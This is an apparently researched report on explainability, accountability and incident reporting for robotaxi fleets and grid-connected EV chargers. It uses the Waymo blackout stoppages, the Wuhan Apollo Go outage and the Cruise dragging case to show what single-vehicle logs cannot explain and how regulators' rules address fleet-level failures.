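# Explainability requirements for safety-critical multi-agent systems: vehicle fleets and power grids

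## Multi-agent systems, explanations and attributions: the basic notions

A multi-agent system is a set of machines or programs that act independently but jointly produce an outcome. Examples include a fleet of driverless taxis and a power grid with thousands of car chargers, batteries and generators that each start and stop on their own. When such a system endangers people or cuts off a service they depend on, somebody has to explain what went wrong. This is harder than for a single machine because every machine involved may have done exactly what its makers intended. Explainability requirements are the rules and expectations about who should give such an explanation, to whom, how soon and in what detail.

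### Agents and what ties them together

An agent is a vehicle, controller or plant that senses its situation and acts on its own within a larger system. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes a similar textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it. These definitions include simple devices that don't learn, such as a thermostat or a charger that reads a price and switches on when it is below a threshold.

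Most authors use "multi-agent system" to mean agents that communicate and collaborate, according to *Agent-Based Modeling of Systems of Systems* (2026). That definition is too narrow for safety purposes. Two cars from rival companies can block each other at a junction even though they exchange no messages and share no aim. The joint outcome is what matters, and at least four kinds of relationship between agents can produce one.

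In the simplest arrangement, a central dispatcher, either a person or a program, makes a decision and many agents carry it out. In April and May 2026, the safety committee of Waymo, an American robotaxi company, twice restricted freeway driving after some of the company's cars had driven into construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives the chronology. On the grid, an electricity supplier can be the dispatcher. Hirth's *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (2026) explains that under tariffs such as Intelligent Octopus Go in Britain, the supplier schedules its customers' car charging based on the wholesale price and offers them cheap charging in return.

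Copies of the same software behave alike without any contact between them. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. In an earlier recall, over cars that drove past stopped school buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists the component as a range of software releases rather than a physical part. The range starts with the release of 20 August 2025 and ends before that of 5 November.

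Home chargers carry the same risk even when only a timer controls them, because chargers with the same default start time switch on together. In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a charge point by default to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes the rate, though the owner can cancel the delay. *The future is smart*, an account of the government's plans by the law firm CMS, explains that the delay is meant to stop large numbers of chargers from switching at the same moment, which could make the grid unstable.

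Agents are linked by the information they receive, such as messages and prices. Hirth reviewed 44 studies of electric cars that respond to prices, and almost all found that the common signal led the cars to charge in the same hours, creating a new peak in demand on the local grid. In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues cite work by Arnott and others on cars waiting in a queue. If all the cars learn of an extra road and switch to it, the delay can grow for everyone. The same could happen to a robotaxi fleet that takes its routes from one traffic feed.

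Agents also affect each other through the road or wire they share. Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco drained their batteries and blocked traffic for hours, as Trock reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026). A dead car holds up the vehicles behind it, whatever their make or software. On the grid, Hirth models 100 households behind one transformer, which must carry their combined load. A car charging at 11 kW draws more than a typical single-family home does at its peak, and a charger that responds only to price has no data on what the neighbours are drawing.

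Real systems combine these ties. In Hirth's model, the price leads the cars to charge at the same time, and their loads add up at the transformer. An investigator who examines each charger separately will find a sensible rule in each and no overload in any.

### Transparency, interpretability, explanation

Authors use "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, transparency answers "what happened", explainability answers "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability answers "why", including what the decision means to the user. Woodgate and colleagues instead assign the "why" to explanation, which they define as an act of communication that gives reasons. They define transparency as the availability of truthful information, and interpretability as a relation between a thing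 and an observer, measurable by how much the observer's predictions improve. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes explainability in the draft standard of that name as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. The standard covers both fixed control rules and machine learning. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) concludes that no easily reusable definition exists and that developers should ask the people concerned what they need.

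Woodgate and colleagues' terminology suits accident investigation best because it separates the record, the reader and the answer. A company can publish a log that nobody outside it can read. An explanation goes further than such a log by answering a stated question about why something happened or was chosen, for someone who must use the answer.

All three notions change when there are several agents. Every car's log may be complete and open, but the logs together may still lack the message or price that moved all the cars at once, so transparency has to cover the interactions too. Transparency can also backfire when the agents themselves receive the extra information, as in the traffic queue. Interpretability changes as well. Anyone can predict one charger that follows the rule "switch on when power is cheap", but predicting a street of them requires knowing how many there are, which cars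 are at home and whether the price moves when the chargers respond.

Woodgate and colleagues distinguish between aggregate and jointly acting groups when explaining behaviour. Members of an aggregate group, such as the students in a classroom, act separately and share only a label, and their behaviour is explained by its causal history. A jointly acting group, such as a committee, plans as if it were one agent, and its intentions explain what it does. Cars that each follow a price form an aggregate group, so it would be a mistake to ask what they were trying to achieve together. That question makes sense if one supplier schedules the same cars, because the supplier has a plan.

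### Attribution

A why-question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) takes this point from Tim Miller's 2019 survey on what people look for in explanations. In an example from Gyevnar's *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations* (2024), a passenger asks the car why it changed lanes and is told that the vehicle in front was slower. This explains why the car changed lanes rather than staying in its lane, but not why the other vehicle was slow or why the car did not change lanes sooner.

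Miller's survey also cites a definition of an explanation as "an assignment of causal responsibility". Attribution goes further by dividing that responsibility among the things that produced an outcome or decision. Input attribution divides responsibility for one controller's decision among the data it received, such as the price, the hour and the weather forecast. Agent attribution divides responsibility for a joint outcome among the agents. Both measure contributions against a baseline, an alternative such as "this fleet does not charge", and changing the baseline can change the split for the same event. One widely used rule, the Shapley value, averages each contributor's effect over all possible orders of adding the contributors.

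An attribution may be part of an explanation, but a column of percentages rarely answers the question somebody asked.

### Accountability and oversight

Accountability means that someone must answer for the outcome. *No One to Blame* (2026) quotes Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a regulator or a parliamentary committee. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that there is no accountability without a possible sanction. For fleets and grids, this suggests that the accountable party is a company or an official, because a device such as a charger cannot be fined.

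Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as a deliberate activity with two core processes, monitoring and intervention. It can take place in real time, or over weeks, as when developers watch a system's aggregate behaviour and retrain it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an effective overseer must have the power to avert the risk, know that it is coming and what would avert it, be able to carry out that action, and want to do so. Many control rooms would struggle to meet these conditions. The knowledge condition is harder to meet when a system has several agents. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight of multi-agent systems may be infeasible, since the interacting parts can produce behaviour that is hard to interpret.

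Organisations sometimes put a person in the loop and treat that person's approval as a transfer of blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who went through three hundred proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent and approved freezing accounts. The organisation is still accountable for the frozen accounts under data protection law, and the approvals are evidence that its oversight failed. The work uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position.

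An overseer and a forum need different explanations. An overseer needs one that arrives before the harm is complete, is short enough to act on, and concerns something they can change. For example, "Three sites start charging at ten and the line cannot carry them" is enough, even though it doesn't explain why the sites chose ten. A forum can wait for months, but it needs an account that it can test against records, from someone with a duty to give it. That account must also cover decisions made long before the event, including who approved the software or designed the tariff.

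On 31 March 2026, robotaxis of Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, began stalling on roads in Wuhan at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). At least 100 cars stopped, and the police attributed this to a "system failure", as Reuters (2026) reported the next day. The investigation was still open, so the police could hardly have said much more. But because the phrase identifies no mechanism or decision, it doesn't help an overseer work out what to switch off or a forum reach a judgment.

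### Who is asking

Sources differ on who needs explanations. P7001 lists five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds technicians and domain experts. P7001 counts operators among those who must supply transparency rather than those who receive it. That works well for a company running its own robots but poorly for a grid control room, where engineers must manage the load from chargers they neither built nor own.

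Four audiences account for most of the need for explanations in fleets and grids, and the Wuhan stoppage illustrates how their questions differ. The operator, the staff who run the fleet or grid, asks, "Which cars can I get moving now, and how?" The regulator, who must decide whether the service may continue and on what terms, asks, "Could the same fault stop the whole fleet again?" The accident investigator asks, "What happened first, and how did it reach a hundred cars?" To help answer that, Winfield and colleagues would provide details of the events leading up to the accident and, ideally, of the machine's internal decisions. The affected person, who may be a passenger on an expressway or a driver stuck behind the stalled car, asks, "Why did this happen to me, and who answers for it?" Lawyers are not counted as a separate audience here because they mostly work from material that others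 have gathered.

### A feeder that trips

From here on, this report uses an invented example. Three fleets of electric vehicles, A, B and C, charge from the same feeder, which is a local power line. The feeder trips, meaning that a protective switch disconnects it, when the load rises above 8 MW. Each fleet has one controller, so it counts as one agent. One evening the price signal sent to all three fleets is low, they charge heavily, and the feeder trips.

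| Fleet | Draw at the ordinary price | Draw at the low price, when the feeder trips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 MW | 6 MW |
| B | 1 MW | 4 MW |
| C | 1 MW | 3 MW |

The mechanism is real, but how often it would overload a line is disputed. Of the 38 simulation studies in Hirth's review, 34 hold the wholesale price fixed however many cars respond to it. In Hirth's own simulation, calibrated to Germany in 2025, half of the households on a local grid have a car that charges in response to the price. With the price held fixed, the local peak rises by 260 per cent, even after adjusting for the extra electricity the cars use. When the price can rise as the cars charge, the increase is only 5 per cent, because higher prices spread the charging over more hours. New peaks are still possible where electric cars are more common than in the country as a whole, though Hirth expects them to be much smaller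 than most earlier studies suggest. Three big fleets on one line are a local cluster of this kind, and they are too small to change a national price.

The question "Why did it trip?" can mean different things. An engineer may take it to mean "Why did the switch open rather than stay closed?" The answer is that the load passed 8 MW and the protection worked as designed. Somebody comparing that evening with the one before wants to know why the load was so high. The answer is the low price, which is a common cause, meaning something shared by many agents that makes them act or fail together. Neither answer mentions a particular fleet. "Why did A draw 6 MW rather than 1?" does, but it concerns a single controller and its data, so it calls for input attribution. "How much of the overload was A's?" calls for agent attribution. "Would the feeder have held if C had stayed at 1 MW?" asks whether C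 was a but-for cause, something without which the trip would not have happened. One can ask this of each fleet in turn, but the answers are not guaranteed to add up to a whole.

A household that lost its supply may instead want to know who should have prevented the outage. The candidates include whoever sent the same low price to all three fleets, the fleet companies that followed it without checking the line, and the grid operator that connected the fleets to a feeder with an 8 MW limit. Metering the load more precisely will not answer this question, because the answer depends on who had a duty to do what.

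## What has to be explained when a whole fleet fails

After a fleet failure, people often disagree about which event needs explaining. On the invented feeder, "Why did it trip?" could mean several things, but everyone knew what had tripped. An event that calls for explanation is a change in what certain agents do, within a stated place and time, compared with what they ordinarily do. Changing the agents, place, time or comparison changes the question, and may change the answer. On the feeder, for example, the data in A's controller can explain A's draw, but not why the total load reached 13 MW, because they contain nothing about B and C.

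The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 shows why explaining one vehicle's behaviour may not explain a fleet's failure. One Waymo car was waiting at a junction where the traffic lights had gone dark. It had asked remote assistance, the staff who answer questions from driverless vehicles without steering them, to confirm that it could cross, and nobody had replied yet. This fully explains why that car stopped, but it is a poor explanation of why cars from the same fleet stood at junctions across the city that evening, because it leaves open why nobody was replying.

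### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) gave its account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state. Some traffic signals were dark as early as noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, such as a blackout, a car also requests confirmation from remote assistance that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply.

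Replies to the cars' requests usually come promptly, and Waymo reported no notable trouble at dark signals during the first hours. At about 3 p.m. it began returning some cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for replies, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and began parking or recalling its cars more quickly.

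In this account, the cars waited because of a rule Waymo had set, not because of a fault in what they had learned about driving. The queue was for human staff. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published soon after the blackout, that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages, and Waymo was adapting them to its current scale. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

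Waymo also reported in the post that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The day looks like a success if each crossing is judged separately, but the figure is much less useful for judging the fleet. Waymo did not separate the crossings that a car made alone from those it made after a long wait, and a few badly placed cars can block a street even if many others get through.

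San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, filed *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) with the Commission on behalf of itself and the city's fire, police and emergency departments. It identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The agency believes the true numbers were higher, because staff prioritized the emergency over paperwork.

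The fire department recorded three cases in which Waymo cars got in its way. In one, a disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that the city had dispatched at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. In another, a car was blocking Grant Avenue, where a fire crew was trying to reach a burning building. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

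The backlog at remote assistance could help explain both of these delays, but it cannot explain the stop at the substation. Firefighters arrived there at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic, more than two and a half hours before requests surged. Explaining the fleet's failure therefore doesn't explain every stop that day, and an investigator would need this car's own record to explain why it stopped.

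### What the regulator asked and what Waymo answered

On 6 January 2026 the Commission's judge sent Waymo and the other parties a list of questions about the blackout. Waymo filed these answers on 30 January:

| The Commission's question | Waymo's answer |
|---|---|
| How many stoppages were there? | 1,593 "stoppage events" between noon and 11 p.m. in the affected area, where 829 Waymo vehicles operated for at least some of that time. In over 96 per cent of cases the vehicle then drove on by itself. People retrieved the vehicle in the rest. |
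| How long did they last before corrective action? | No durations. Waymo gave only the times when requests surged (about 5 p.m.) and when it suspended service (about 5:55 p.m.). |
| What caused them? | Slow replies from remote assistance, in a subset of cases. Other stops may have come from erratic drivers, congestion or routine traffic. |
| How did they affect police, fire and other first responders? | Waymo would not speculate. It knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand. |
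| What corrective action has the company taken? | An internal alert when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. |
| Were there passengers, and how did they get out? | No number. Waymo described its general instructions to riders, who may leave a stopped car if they choose. |
| Did other companies have similar stoppages? | No answer. |

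Waymo attributed the stops at dark junctions to slow replies, and the total of 1,593 stops to both slow replies and everyday situations such as a congested merge. Both statements can be true, but a reader who applies the first explanation to the total will overestimate how many stops slow replies caused.

The slow replies also need explaining. Waymo did not report how many requests it received, how many staff were answering them or how long a typical reply took, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the backlog or test whether more staff would have prevented it.

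The explanation also has to cover the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives said the company did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service because its practice is to get riders to their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. They added that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. The explanation for the delay therefore involves managers who were relying on another company's forecast.

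Waymo's corrective actions likewise deal with the fleet as a whole. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said at the hearing that the company can now tell all its cars about a regional outage, so they need not contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should shrink the queue, but it also removes a check that Waymo once considered prudent. A regulator would want to know how safely the cars cross without that check, and Waymo's filing contains no figures on this.

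### What Waymo withheld

At a conference before the Commission on 9 January, three weeks before it filed its answers, Waymo refused to give the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline. Its representative cited "trade secret" concerns, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. The Commission's judge, Mason (2026), in *E-mail Ruling Party Responses to Questions from January 6, 2026 E-mail Ruling*, then required any company that objected to answering in public to file a motion, a declaration with enough factual detail to support each claim, and a redacted public version. The company also had to give the full answers to the judge and the responsible commissioner under seal.

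Waymo published the stop count, which it described as a voluntary disclosure, but kept its claim to confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. As a result, SFMTA could see how many stops there had been but not where each one happened or how long it lasted. The city would need those details to compare the stops with ambulance routes, fire stations and transit lines.

The secrecy fits poorly with the purpose of the data. When the Commission created the reporting duty in November 2024, it said the data would "inform public understanding" of how interruptions to driverless services affect passengers and public safety (CPUC, 2024). A company may have fair reasons to hide its staffing model from competitors, but it is harder to see why the place and length of a stop on a public road would be a trade secret, since anyone there could have timed it.

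City supervisors, the members of San Francisco's legislature, got less information than the Commission did. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), the company declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, what the ratio of remote operators to vehicles was, or when it would have more capacity to respond. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the hearing did reveal that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The supervisors couldn't work out the ratio from that total without knowing how many assistants were on shift that evening and how many cars in other cities they were also helping.

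Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, acknowledged that the city cannot regulate robotaxi companies. In Bovens's terms, the supervisors were a forum that could impose few consequences. The Commission controls Waymo's permit to carry passengers.

### Counting stops and counting cars

Waymo counted 1,593 stops and had 829 vehicles in the area, an average of about 1.9 stops per vehicle. One car can stop many times, but SFCTA wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at darkened intersections or in traffic lanes", and Local News Matters likewise described more than 1,500 vehicles as inoperable. Both figures are almost twice the number of Waymo cars in the area.

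That average doesn't show how the stops were distributed across the fleet. The same total could come from all 829 cars stopping about twice each, or from 100 cars stopping about 16 times each. If nearly every car stopped, an investigator would look for a common cause, such as the confirmation rule or the shortage of replies. If a small group accounted for most of the stops, the investigator would ask what those cars had in common, perhaps a neighbourhood or a software version. Waymo has the data to tell these cases apart, but its filing doesn't include the number of different cars that stopped.

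SFCTA also gave "at least 63" as the number of manual retrievals. This is consistent with Waymo's percentage, because if cars drove on after more than 96 per cent of 1,593 stops, at most 63 stops remain. But some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the flow of traffic, so the retrievals are not a count of blocked roads either. The percentage also doesn't measure how long the other stops lasted, since a car that waited 40 minutes for a reply and then drove off counts the same as one that waited two. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the cars were stopped for at least 53 hours in total, and the true figure could be far higher.

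Outages are also hard to compare when they are reported in different units. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) called the San Francisco outage similar to the one in Wuhan but "less dramatic". Readers cannot check this against the published numbers, because a Wuhan police officer counted vehicles and Waymo counted stops.

### Whether a stopped car needed help

The Commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle "cannot proceed" without outside assistance. The duration is easy to read from a log, but the need for assistance is harder to establish because it rests on a counterfactual claim that the car would have stayed put if nobody had helped.

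Waymo raised this problem when the Commission adopted the definition, and again in its filing on the blackout. It argued that without an expert's manual review of each stop, one cannot always be certain that the car needed the help it received. Suppose a car asks for confirmation, a reply arrives after three minutes and the car leaves. The log shows the order of events, but not whether a gap in traffic would have let the car go a few seconds later without the reply.

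This objection is a good reason not to read 1,593 as the number of times a car needed help, but a weaker reason not to investigate further. The Commission can estimate what share of the stops required help without being certain about each one. Experts could review a random sample of 200 and estimate that share to within about seven percentage points at the 95 per cent confidence level. SFMTA proposed that city staff and the companies review the data together, partly to find patterns useful for disaster planning.

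The metric can also understate a problem. A car that holds up a junction for 110 seconds at each of ten dark signals produces no stoppage events, even though it delays the drivers behind it by more than 18 minutes in total. Waymo's total covers only noon to 11 p.m. on 20 December, but SFMTA noted press reports of further stoppages on the following days. These limits matter much more if someone uses the figure to measure the harm than if they use it as a rough alarm.

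### Wuhan and the missing cause

After the Wuhan outage of March 2026 stopped at least 100 Apollo Go cars, the public was given only a label for the cause. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one passenger's experience. The car's screen displayed a message saying that the driving system was abnormal and that staff would arrive within about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault. The police later called it a "system failure". These descriptions could all refer to the same fault, but each would lead an engineer to look for it in a different place.

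Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a cloud communication or software problem had triggered a "safe stop" in the cars. By July some coverage was presenting one of these possibilities as fact. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, states without giving a source that a lost connection to the cloud platform made each car stop where it was.

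No official account had established the cause by early September 2026. A Wuhan transport official had promised in April that the authorities would publish their findings. In July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report, noted that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause. FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Apollo Go had still not published the cause or details of its repairs, although its cars were again taking passengers in some outer districts of Wuhan.

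Meanwhile, regulators stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, which prevented every company, not only Baidu, from enlarging its fleet, starting a test project or entering a new city. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), also from Bloomberg, attributes this to people familiar with the decision. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said that their own services were running normally. Regulators resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June.

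Regulators may know far more than they have published, and the freeze may have been a sensible precaution, but a rival company cannot tell from the words "system failure" whether its own cars share the weakness. If the lost-connection account is right, the useful questions are why the shared platform failed, why it had no working backup, and why the cars responded by stopping in the road. An investigator would also ask whether the rest of the Wuhan fleet kept driving, since a difference between the cars that stopped and those that didn't would be a strong clue to the cause.

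凤凰网科技 reports that a draft national standard completed in June would require a car to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance with its own onboard systems. The rule would make sense whatever happened in Wuhan. It would also have applied to cars like those in San Francisco, which were waiting for people rather than a network.

### Questions that no single car can answer

A perfect explanation of every decision one of Waymo's 829 cars made that day would show why the car requested confirmation at one dark signal and not at another. If the car was the one at the substation, the explanation might also show why it was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m. It would not explain why requests overwhelmed the staff at five o'clock rather than at noon, which depended on how many other cars were sending requests at the same time and how many staff were there to reply.

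Combining all the cars' logs would answer several of the questions that the city and the Commission were left with, including how long the stops lasted. The times of requests and replies across the fleet would show how the wait grew, and the cars' positions would show which streets they blocked at the same time. But the company's managers would have to explain why the company chose its staffing level, trusted PG&E's forecast and ran the service until 5:55 p.m.

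The trouble with the hotline also predated the blackout. On 20 December, dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had delayed its answers. But SFMTA described similar trouble from 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company. An account that begins at noon on 20 December leaves out the June calls and makes it look as if the blackout alone caused the unanswered calls.

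Answering the Commission's question about other companies also requires records from more than one fleet. If another company's cars crossed the same dark junctions without requesting confirmation, the comparison would help show how much Waymo's confirmation rule contributed to its cars stopping. If the other company's cars also stopped, the outage and the traffic would look like more important causes.

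San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, wrote that it was hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut, and that preparing for future emergencies mattered more than "precise attribution". It asked for the number, duration and location of stops, emergency plans suited to the size of each fleet, and joint exercises to test those plans, none of which would have come from dividing the blame among 829 cars.

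## Records, incident reports and safety cases for automated vehicles

After the blackout, San Francisco's agencies asked for the number, length and location of stops, which a log can supply. Regulators also ask companies for incident reports and safety cases. These records serve different purposes, though people often call all of them "transparency".

A record is data captured as events happen, such as video, speeds, or the messages between a car and remote assistance. An incident report is the company's own account of what happened, written afterwards. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, including why certain things should not happen. All three can be complete and accurate without explaining a decision. For example, a log and an incident report can both include the fact that a car pulled over at 9:30 p.m. but not the reason.

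### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then began pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's video showed the dragging, but what its staff showed regulators the next day is disputed. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated vehicles, said it saw only the footage up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings, but that poor internet connections had probably interfered. It also concluded that staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written crash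 reports to NHTSA described the impact but left out the dragging.

Neither the video nor the reports showed why the car had moved. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, examined the car's data and found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The car then pulled over, which was its planned response to a side collision. Other Cruise cars had the same collision response, so the company recalled 950 of them in November 2023.

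The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to a background paper by the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the suspension covered both the company's deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. The later fines were small by comparison: $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

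Cruise had the recording all along, and its staff decided what to point out. Regulators need either a copy that the company cannot edit or the power to take the original. The truth came out within weeks, but this was a collision on a public street, where a witness could have described the dragging. Regulators depend even more on the company's records when a whole fleet fails, because nobody on the street can see a queue of remote assistance requests.

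### California's rules of April 2026

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and summarised them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Together with a summary by the law firm Covington, it gives these main duties:

| What the manufacturer must do | For whom | How fast | One vehicle or the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a safety case | DMV | Before it gets a permit | Every vehicle under the permit |
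| Report system failures, immobilisations, hard braking, collisions and miles driven | DMV | Periodically | Single events, which the DMV can add up |
| Respond to a police notice that a car broke a traffic law | Authorities | 72 hours | One vehicle |
| Answer a first responder's call | Police, fire and ambulance crews | 30 seconds | Usually one vehicle |
| Direct cars to leave an emergency zone | Local emergency officials | Two minutes | All cars in or near the zone |

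The safety case has to address at least 14 areas, and Covington expects the DMV to evaluate its substance, with outside experts if necessary. Federal practice is much weaker. For years NHTSA has invited companies to publish voluntary self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on, and companies have mostly sent general descriptions of their products. California's standard still leaves a lot to the DMV's judgment, because a deployment permit requires that there be no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define.

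The California safety case must cover operations as well as hardware and software, and for fleets, operations include the staffing of remote assistance. To make a convincing safety case for its cars, Waymo would have to state how many requests its staff can answer at once and what the cars do when more arrive. These two factors were central to Waymo's problems during the blackout of December 2025, and no examination of the driving software would have revealed them.

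The new reports also cover events without a crash, such as immobilisations. These closely resemble the stoppage events that robotaxi companies already report to the utilities commission. The DMV's rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged. By contrast, California DMV's *Express Terms*, a December 2025 draft of the deployment rules, defines a data recorder that covers the 30 seconds before a collision. Such a recorder would not preserve data about a car that waits at a dark traffic signal without hitting anything.

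The emergency duties address some of the city's complaints about the blackout, when a dispatcher was still on hold after ten minutes. The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction to its cars, so a car stuck in gridlock may take much longer to leave.

If a company's cars endanger the public, the DMV can now limit the size of its fleet and where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive. Previously it had less precise measures, such as suspending a permit. The DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour before deciding. A limit on fleet size addresses problems that arise only when many cars operate at once, and a regulator can impose it without finding fault with any particular car.

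The rules may not last in this form. Covington reports that the California Teamsters union has vowed to sue and that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn them.

### The federal crash order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, requires the companies it names to report certain crashes to the agency if an automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. It also covers cars with partial automation, in which a human must keep watching the road.

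A company has five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is struck. For fully automated systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle is towed away. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles must be reported by the fifteenth of the following month if they meet a damage threshold or certain other conditions. Deadlines are counted from when the company receives notice of the crash, and an allegation in the press counts as notice. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

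NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep its crash-reporting order in its current form, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning system based on individual crash reports, which the agency can supplement by requesting more information when it investigates. NHTSA therefore declined to make companies report near-misses, which would add to their burden, or the total miles their fleets drive. Without mileage, nobody can tell from these reports whether a company with twice as many crashes is more dangerous or just drives more.

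None of the 1,593 stops during the blackout would have triggered a report unless it led to a crash. The order also leaves out collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated one, nobody was hurt and the damage was less than $1,000. NHTSA wanted to filter out minor incidents in which a stationary car was struck. This is reasonable for a single car, but a fleet that stops in traffic could cause dozens of these collisions in one evening, and none would appear in the federal data.

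Reported crashes are harder for outsiders to connect than they need to be, because a company may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative. The version would show whether five crashes in five cities involved the same software. NHTSA sees the unredacted reports, so it can still make the connection.

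Some commenters wanted an independent check on what companies report. NHTSA replied that verification would delay the reports, and that it already compares them with police reports, press coverage and complaints. Delay is a good reason not to verify reports before companies file them, but it does not rule out auditing a sample against the cars' raw data a month later, which might have caught Cruise's omission. Consumer Reports (2025) had criticised the amended order for doing little about under-reporting.

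NHTSA also wants federal requirements to replace what it calls an onerous patchwork of state laws. If the current crash order replaced California's reports, regulators would lose the data on immobilisations, which is the data most likely to show that a whole fleet has stopped.

Federal officials are nevertheless looking at more than crashes. In July 2026 they told developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. The same month, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

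### The UN regulation and Britain's Act

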